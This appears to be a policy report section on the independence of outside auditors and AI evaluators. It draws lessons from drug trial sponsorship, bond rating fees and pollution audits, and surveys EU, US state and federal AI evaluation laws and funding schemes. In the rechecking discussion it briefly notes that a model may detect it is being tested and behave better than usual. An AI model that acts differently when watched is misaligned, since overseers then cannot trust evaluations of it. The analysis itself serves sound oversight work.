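| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other funding | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

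A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured the treatment, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored ones would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to be very useful. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

The usual checks for bias didn't explain the difference. Reviewers of medical evidence normally ask whether a trial assigned patients at random, hid upcoming assignments, kept patients and doctors from knowing who got which drug (blinding), followed up every patient and reported all its planned outcomes. Industry-sponsored studies did about as well as the others on these checks, and better on blinding.

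But a company can pass all of these checks and still bias the result. It can compare its drug with a weak competitor, ask a question to which it already knows the answer, or run several trials and publish only the favorable ones. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) also lists "spin" in how researchers write up their conclusions, which fits the last row of the table. A checklist for AI evaluations could fail in the same way, because a developer might get full marks for a carefully run, fully documented test that was too easy to separate a dangerous model from a safe one.

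The Cochrane figures could also arise without bias, if companies tend to fund trials of drugs that really are better. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, controlled for this by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

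Across 509 published trials, a drug looked 49% more effective relative to the alternatives when its manufacturer was involved. Trials of the antidepressant paroxetine against a placebo give an idea of what this can mean. In sponsored trials, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded, compared with 31% on the placebo. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%. A doctor who read only the first group of trials would think that the drug helped one patient in six, while a doctor who read only the second would think it helped one in fifty. (Paroxetine is one of the more dramatic cases.)

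Most of the difference seems to have come from unpublished trials. Oostrom found little sign that companies had chosen more favourable doses, patients or trial lengths, though some features of a trial don't appear in the data. The effect shrank by about 20% when she added the unpublished trials she could find, and by about 50 to 90% when she assumed that many more were missing, depending on how many. Leaving trials unpublished is similar to testing ten variants of an AI model and publishing only the best result.

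The effect was also smaller in trials published after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Other rules and habits changed around the same time, so registration may not account for the whole difference. The result is still encouraging for AI, because developers could register their tests without giving up control of them.

Other research suggests that a funder's control over a trial matters more than the funding itself. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight studies that compared similar trials, 2,725 in total, and found no statistically significant effect of commercial funding overall. Some of the eight studies looked at funding alone, and these showed no clear difference. Others looked at whether the funder was in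 a position to influence the trial, and in these, trials at high risk of influence exaggerated the benefits by about 12% on average (95% confidence interval 3 to 21%).

The researchers planned this comparison in advance, which makes it more believable, but they said it needed confirming. A larger project may eventually do that. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, presents a database of 4,936 trials. Its preliminary result, from about a fifth of the data, is that commercially funded trials exaggerate benefits by about 10%.

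Highly cited trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. When industry was the only funder, 92% of the results favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% when there were other funders. An outside funder may have restrained the company, or companies may prefer to share the cost of trials they expect to fail.

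If control matters more than payment, a paid AI evaluator that chooses its own tests and publishes freely may be more reliable than an unpaid one whose report the developer can edit. Transluce's refusal of OpenAI's money would then be less important than its control over the text.

Industry sponsorship doesn't always push results in the sponsor's favour, either. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal experiments on statins, a type of heart drug, and found larger benefits in the studies without industry sponsorship. A company about to spend heavily on human trials has a good reason to want accurate results first, while an academic may just want a striking paper. Yet the industry-sponsored studies still drew favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28). AI developers may likewise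 be more accurate in the tests they run for their own use than in what they say about those tests afterwards.

### Who pays for bond ratings

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for these grades, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

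*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Because both agencies were rating the same bonds, a general improvement in the economy can't explain the change.

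Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category and the rest not moving. This modest rise reduced the interest on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain, such as those likely to bring in higher fees, or where the issuer had a greater need for a better grade.

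However, a higher rating may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that companies tell more to an agency they have a contract with. After the change to issuer pay, the more generous ratings went to companies that turned out to be more profitable, and agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults than those paid by investors.

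Both accounts could be partly right, since an agency can become better informed and more lenient at the same time. The pattern Jiang and colleagues found does not fit easily with better information as the explanation, though weaker borrowers may also have the most private information to share. AI evaluators face the same trade-off between access and independence. METR learned things inside Anthropic that no outsider could have, but it depended on Anthropic for access.

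A long relationship with a rating agency seems to help borrowers more than investors. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had been with an agency longer got better ratings than similar companies but were no less likely to default. If their ratings were better because the agency had got to know good borrowers, they should have defaulted less. Investors apparently noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings implied.

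Having someone else pay the evaluator doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the new payer also wants a particular answer. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors have to hold extra capital against low-rated bonds, so they benefit when a risky, high-yield bond gets a good rating. Similarly, a business that has built its products on an AI model might not want an evaluator to find the model unsafe, even if the business is paying for the evaluation.

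### What carries over to AI

In all three fields, evaluators or researchers tended to produce results that suited whoever paid or chose them, and AI is unlikely to be an exception. But the size of the effect varied widely, from a fifth of a rating category to false reports on more than a quarter of readings, so nobody can use a figure from one of these fields to correct an AI evaluation report.

The Gujarat reform worked partly because someone could go back and measure the pollution again. Rechecking is in one respect easier in AI, because a developer can give a second team an exact copy of the model that the first team tested, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. Random rechecks would therefore work well for benchmark scores. But no instrument measures whether the risk from a model is "very low", and there is no equivalent of a bond default to show a few years later who was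 right, so a second team can only offer another opinion about that risk.

Rechecking also works best when evaluators produce many results. If a random fifth of all results were rechecked, a Gujarat auditor who faked ten would have an 89% chance of at least one recheck (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An AI evaluator that published two misleading reports in a year would have only a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²). Rechecking every important AI report would avoid this problem, but it would take a lot of work. A Gujarat auditor spent about three days a year at each factory, while METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for more than eleven weeks.

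Random assignment needs many evaluators who can do the same job. The researchers in Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms to choose from, and more firms wanted to take part than the study needed. Only a few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, and they have different specialities, so a lottery might assign Apollo Research, which specialises in deception, to study biological weapons. Changing evaluators every year would also waste effort, because each new one has to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated audits of this kind.

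One advantage of having few evaluators is that people can follow each one's reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that this can give auditors better reasons to be honest, but they point out that it hasn't been enough in the United States, where a handful of firms dominate auditing and credit ratings.

A Gujarat auditor who annoyed one factory could look for work at hundreds of others, but an AI evaluator has only a handful of leading developers to work with. An unpaid evaluator such as METR also hopes for another invitation rather than another fee, so paying it from a central pool would not change its incentive to please the developer. The Gujarat rule that a factory had to accept its assigned auditor would help.

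The biggest difference is that an AI evaluator can change the test more easily. Gujarat auditors measured listed pollutants at set places by standard methods and compared the results with a legal limit. To make a dirty factory look clean, they had to write down a false number, which a second reading could expose. An AI evaluator can get a low score on a hacking test by making less effort to elicit the model's abilities. If a second team repeats the test with the same setup, it will get the same low score and appear to confirm the result. So the people who recheck AI evaluations need the freedom and the computing budget to try harder than the first team did.

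Checks may also need to come as a surprise. Factories in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming, even under the new system, and could have run their filters harder that day. The engineers who checked the auditors' work arrived unannounced. In AI, the model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, and a second team that uses the same kind of test will have the same problem.

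## Laws and payment schemes meant to secure independence

The Gujarat reform depended on a regulator that could make factories accept an auditor they hadn't chosen. Hardly anyone has had that power over AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators access during 2026 because they had promised to, and either company could stop. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have started to write rules, but few of the rules require an outside evaluation, and those that do let the company choose the evaluator.

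| Law | Status | Is an outside evaluation compulsory? | Who approves evaluators? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In effect, but companies choose whether to sign | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | Nobody yet. The EU's AI Office is developing a scoring system | EU enforcement began in August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, a yearly compliance audit of large developers | Nobody | From 1 January 2028 |
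| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | A state agency | Agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | No, but auditors must register | Nobody, though the state can remove auditors from its register | From 1 January 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No | The state, for up to five organisations | Pilot programme |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Proposed July 2026 | Yes, twice a year for very large developers | The Commerce Department | Not law |
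| New York City Local Law 144 | Enacted 2021 | Yes, a yearly bias audit of hiring tools | Nobody | Enforced since July 2023 |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The Code of Practice sets out one way to do this. Companies can comply by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules have covered new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older ones comply.

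A company that signs the Code must have its models assessed by qualified, independent outside evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company can skip this evaluation if it has shown that the model is comparably safe to an earlier one, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after making reasonable efforts.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines an independent evaluator as one that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and is free from its control when reaching conclusions. An evaluator that gets 80% of its income from one developer would presumably fail this test, but it's less clear whether one that gets 10% would.

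The exception for comparably safe models is more worrying, because the developer makes the comparison. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially add to the risk. The developer must also foresee no new way for the model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would make it more dangerous. But a developer who makes little effort at elicitation could end up excusing a new model from outside testing. The reference model can also be one that was on sale before the Code came out, even if no outsider ever tested it. The Code does call for a wide safety margin to allow for errors, and a developer whose new model is clearly its most capable yet should find it hard to use this exception.

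The exception covers companies that can't find an evaluator, but whether they can find one depends on the terms they offer. If a developer allows five days of testing and insists on editing the report, suitable evaluators may well refuse the job.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, is working on a way to score evaluators for their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at a workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the workshop in October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the participants liked the proposal but suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, and the AI Office may still change its views. Scoring suits independence because independence comes in degrees.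 But if the AI Office added the two scores together, an evaluator's strong qualifications could offset being half-owned by the developer, so setting a minimum for each score would be safer.

These scores are for evaluators that developers engage. The European Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, but its *Call for participants* (2026) excludes them from the exercise. The power to appoint experts matters more for independence than any scoring system, because the developer can't choose them.

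After a model's release, the Code also requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless comparably safe models are available. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow certain rules, and should normally let them publish within 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbour that researchers have asked for, but each company sets its own criteria for who gets access.

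### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois is the only US state to require an independent audit of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law covers companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would not cover a company that built equally dangerous models with less computing than that.

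Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model. An auditor checks whether the company did these things and how good its internal controls are, but doesn't have to test a model. The framework must describe the company's approach to using outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them for any particular test. A company that promises outside tests before every release can be fined for skipping one, but it can reduce that risk by promising less.

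Under the act, the developer picks the auditor and pays for the audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest". Anthropic presumably couldn't hire Goodfire if it still held shares in Goodfire, but OpenAI could, because the ban covers only the company being audited. It's less clear whether Anthropic could hire Accenture, which it already pays to evaluate its models.

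Auditors get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can make them read confidential documents on site and stop them from taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, with an explanation of the redactions where possible. The state officials who enforce the law also get the redacted copy, so they may see less than the auditor did.

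A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, and for OpenAI or Anthropic it is a much smaller share, so the penalties work mainly through publicity.

### California's designated organisations and registered auditors

California's SB 813 creates a category of evaluator called an independent verification organisation, or IVO. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide how organisations can apply for this status and what could make them lose it. Companies don't have to use an IVO, but one that does can cite the audit if someone sues it over harm from its AI. The court must treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive.

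The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) resembles the EU's definition of independence but treats financial dependence differently. The agency has to consider whether an IVO is free of "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The EU also rules out financial dependence, while California lets IVOs accept market-rate fees if the fees don't depend on the result and the IVO manages its conflicts of interest. The evaluator that gets 80% of its income from one developer might therefore qualify in California.

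AB 1405 covers people who audit whether an AI system's controls meet state law. From 2029 these auditors must register with the same agency. They must send it a description of their methods, but the agency doesn't have to check whether the methods are sound before listing the auditors.

The conduct rules are more useful. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't assess their own work, and anyone who worked for the client in a significant role on the subject of the audit within the past 12 months can't be on the audit team. Nobody working on the audit can seek or negotiate a job with the client. METR's November assessment probably wasn't a covered audit, but if it had been, the METR employee who was in job talks with Anthropic at the time would have broken this last rule.

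Earlier drafts of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version dropped this, so an auditor can apply for a job with the client as soon as they sign the report. Licensed accountants are exempt from the bill's independence standards if they follow their own profession's rules. Those rules are strict about shares and fees, but accountants wrote them with company accounts in mind.

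### Connecticut's pilot and the proposals in Congress

Connecticut will let the state approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against standards that the state sets. According to Kalkar and colleagues, companies that pass can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also to look for the most lenient IVO.

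The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would go much further. Very large developers would have to let an IVO check every six months that they were reducing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Department would license the IVOs, and CAISI, its testing centre, would develop standards for the evaluations. Licensing would let the government remove a bad evaluator from the market, which Illinois has no obvious way to do. But it would also let an administration withhold licences from evaluators it disliked.

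A separate federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license the IVOs itself. The draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This would stop a developer from using a lawsuit to punish a critical report, but it would also protect a careless evaluator. The draft would also override some state AI laws, so a weak federal rule could replace a stronger state one.

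### The record of New York City's hiring law

Most of these laws are too new to have a record, but New York City's Local Law 144 has a discouraging one. The law bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, and divides each rate by that of the most-selected group. If the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

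The city's definition of an independent auditor is quite good. The auditor must be able to exercise objective and impartial judgement, and can't have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a direct or significant indirect financial interest in either. The auditor can accept ordinary audit fees, though, and the employer or vendor chooses which auditor to pay.

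But few employers published an audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found audit reports from only 18, or about 5%. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law.

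The city relied mostly on complaints to enforce the law, but few applicants know that an algorithm rejected them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the city had received two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

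A better definition of independence would have done little about this, because the law failed before auditors' conflicts of interest could matter. The AI laws partly share this weakness. Under the EU's Code, a developer decides whether its new model is comparably safe. In Illinois, the duty to have an audit depends on how much computing power a company used, which outsiders can't easily verify. Both would work better if companies had to publish a statement explaining why they were exempt. But there are only a few leading AI developers, so a missing audit would be much easier to notice than in a city with thousands of employers.

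### Who pays and who chooses

No law enacted so far changes the arrangement in which a company hires its own evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues, who want to replace this arrangement, compare several ways of paying evaluators. All four are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and also work for other evaluation organisations, so they could benefit from a law that forced companies to fund evaluations. Their payment mechanisms can be judged on their merits, but they also argue that IVOs should evaluate ordinary businesses' use of AI, which would greatly enlarge the market for evaluations.

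| Scheme | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fees | The developer | The developer | Evaluators want to be hired again |
| Pooled industry fund | Several developers, voluntarily | The fund's managers | Developers can stop contributing |
| Levy with central allocation | Developers, by law | A central administrator | Developers can lobby the administrator and lawmakers |
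| Random assignment | Anyone | A lottery among qualified evaluators | Developers can lobby over who qualifies, and offer jobs |
| Public budget | Taxpayers | The government | Politicians can cut the budget or want a particular result |

With direct fees, the developer pays the evaluator. Suppose an evaluation costs $2 million, and a favourable report raises the chance of another contract from 50% to 90%. Being lenient is then worth $800,000 to the evaluator (0.4 × $2 million). Illinois and California both ban payments that depend on the result, but this doesn't remove the $800,000 incentive, because it comes from the possible next contract and the fee for the current report is the same whatever it finds. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that small evaluators are especially vulnerable to becoming dependent on the companies they assess.

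With a pooled fund, developers pay into the fund and its managers hire the evaluators, so a developer can't withhold the next contract from an evaluator whose report it disliked. Clothing brands have a similar arrangement in the International Accord, where they pay fees on a sliding scale for a programme that improves safety in textile factories. Its weakness is that brands can choose not to join. If five AI developers contributed equally to a voluntary fund and one left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income, and its managers would consider that loss before hiring the same evaluator again.

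Funding an evaluator through a trust can protect its independence for a while. Meta gave $130 million over six years to an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, and the trustees must agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. But the board still relies on Meta for more money when the trust runs low, so an evaluator funded this way would be less independent near the end of the six years than at the start.

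Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory levy. Developers would pay a fee based on how much evaluation their models needed, and a fund administrator would choose and pay the IVO. IVOs would compete by submitting evaluation plans, and cost would be compared only among bids that were good enough. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't pick a different one. The administrator would pay the IVO for completing agreed stages of the work, and some of the fund would be set aside for repeat tests that neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto.

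This would remove most of the $800,000 incentive, because pleasing the developer would no longer win the next contract. It would also prevent developers from quietly dropping an awkward evaluator. But evaluators would then want to please the administrator, and if the administrator hated complaints from developers, evaluators would learn to avoid causing them.

The Gujarat trial is a closer precedent for Kalkar and colleagues' proposal than the American examples they give. US listed companies must pay a fee to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, but the companies still hire and pay the auditors themselves. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, but they still run their own clinical trials. Both schemes fund oversight while leaving the first round of testing under the company's influence.

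Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, and can appoint the expert itself while the firm pays. A state could adopt this for AI, which would be simpler than building a fund. The expert would still deal with the firm over access and invoices, but the regulator would choose the expert for the next review.

Random assignment doesn't provide funding, so it has to be combined with one of the other schemes. It prevents the developer and the administrator from favouring a friendly evaluator. People would then argue instead about which evaluators are eligible, and a developer could try to have its harshest critics excluded for lacking qualifications or adequate security. Random assignment also doesn't stop a developer from offering the evaluator's staff a job, so it needs a rule against this, like the one removed from AB 1405.

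If taxpayers fund an evaluator, no developer can withhold the money. A finance minister still can, and a government that is courting AI companies or buying their products might prefer not to hear bad news. Government pay also makes it hard to hire people whom AI companies want. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, instead takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and keeps its scientific review committees separate from these sponsors. Because the two funders want different things, neither can easily dictate the institute's findings, though either could still damage it by leaving.

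A levy with central allocation seems the best of these schemes for compulsory evaluations, with a lottery to choose between equally suitable evaluators. It would need a law, and none of the schemes solves the problem of access. Kalkar and colleagues therefore also want a neutral authority that can make binding decisions when a developer refuses a request for information.

### Cost and the supply of evaluators

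One objection to these measures is that they would cost too much. The agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405, which mainly set up a register, would have cost California $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Illinois avoids this problem by charging large developers for the cost of administering its law.

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers*, complain that the state has required an audit from a profession that doesn't exist. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has written such standards for auditing a frontier AI company's safety. According to Citizen Portal, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce similarly called AB 1405 premature because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's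 quality.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took about 28 weeks of one person's work (2.5 people for a little over 11 weeks). If six developers each had an assessment of that size twice a year for each of four risks, the 48 assessments would take roughly 1,300 weeks of work, or about 29 people working full-time. At $500,000 per person, this would cost around $15 million a year, which is half a per cent of the combined revenue of six companies that only just met Illinois's threshold. Computing would cost extra, and METR relied heavily on tests that Anthropic had already run, so the true figure could be several times higher, but the leading developers could still easily afford it.

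Finding 29 such people is harder than paying them, since they need to understand subjects as different as biology and computer security. Evaluating every business that uses AI, as Kalkar and colleagues would like, would take far more people. Licences could make the shortage worse. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* warns that strict credentials could artificially limit the supply of evaluators. California's slow timetable makes some sense, because a state that licensed evaluators today would mostly be licensing the few organisations that already exist.

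### Capture and false confidence

Regulators and evaluators can also come to serve the industry they are meant to check, which is called capture. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law. They had less reason to object to an audit by a firm of their own choosing, though their support doesn't make it a bad law. California's agency must include engineers from competing AI companies in the groups that advise on standards for IVOs. These engineers know a lot that the agency doesn't, and including rivals may stop one company from writing rules for itself, but it won't stop the companies from agreeing on rules that suit all of them.

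Kalkar and colleagues also worry about capture by an ideology. Evaluators and developers' staff often hold similar views about which risks matter, and most of the new laws concentrate on catastrophes. Illinois, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gave thousands of people slightly bad medical advice would probably not count. But Kalkar and colleagues have an agenda too, since they want evaluators to spend more time on everyday harms. No list of risks is neutral, so legislators should choose one openly instead of leaving the choice to whoever wins the licence.

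Official approval could also make people trust evaluations more than they should. California will publish a notice that its criteria aren't an endorsement of any AI system, but a company could still advertise that a "state-designated" organisation had verified its model, and few customers will look for the notice. In Illinois, a developer with a weak safety framework could follow it perfectly and get a clean audit. The public would hear, accurately, that the company had passed an independent safety audit, even though the auditor might never have tested the model.

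Two changes would reduce this danger. Illinois could require auditors to list what they couldn't assess and any important gaps in their evidence, as AB 1405 does. Kalkar and colleagues would also let an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result. A developer that withheld its records would then publicly receive that finding instead of a pass.
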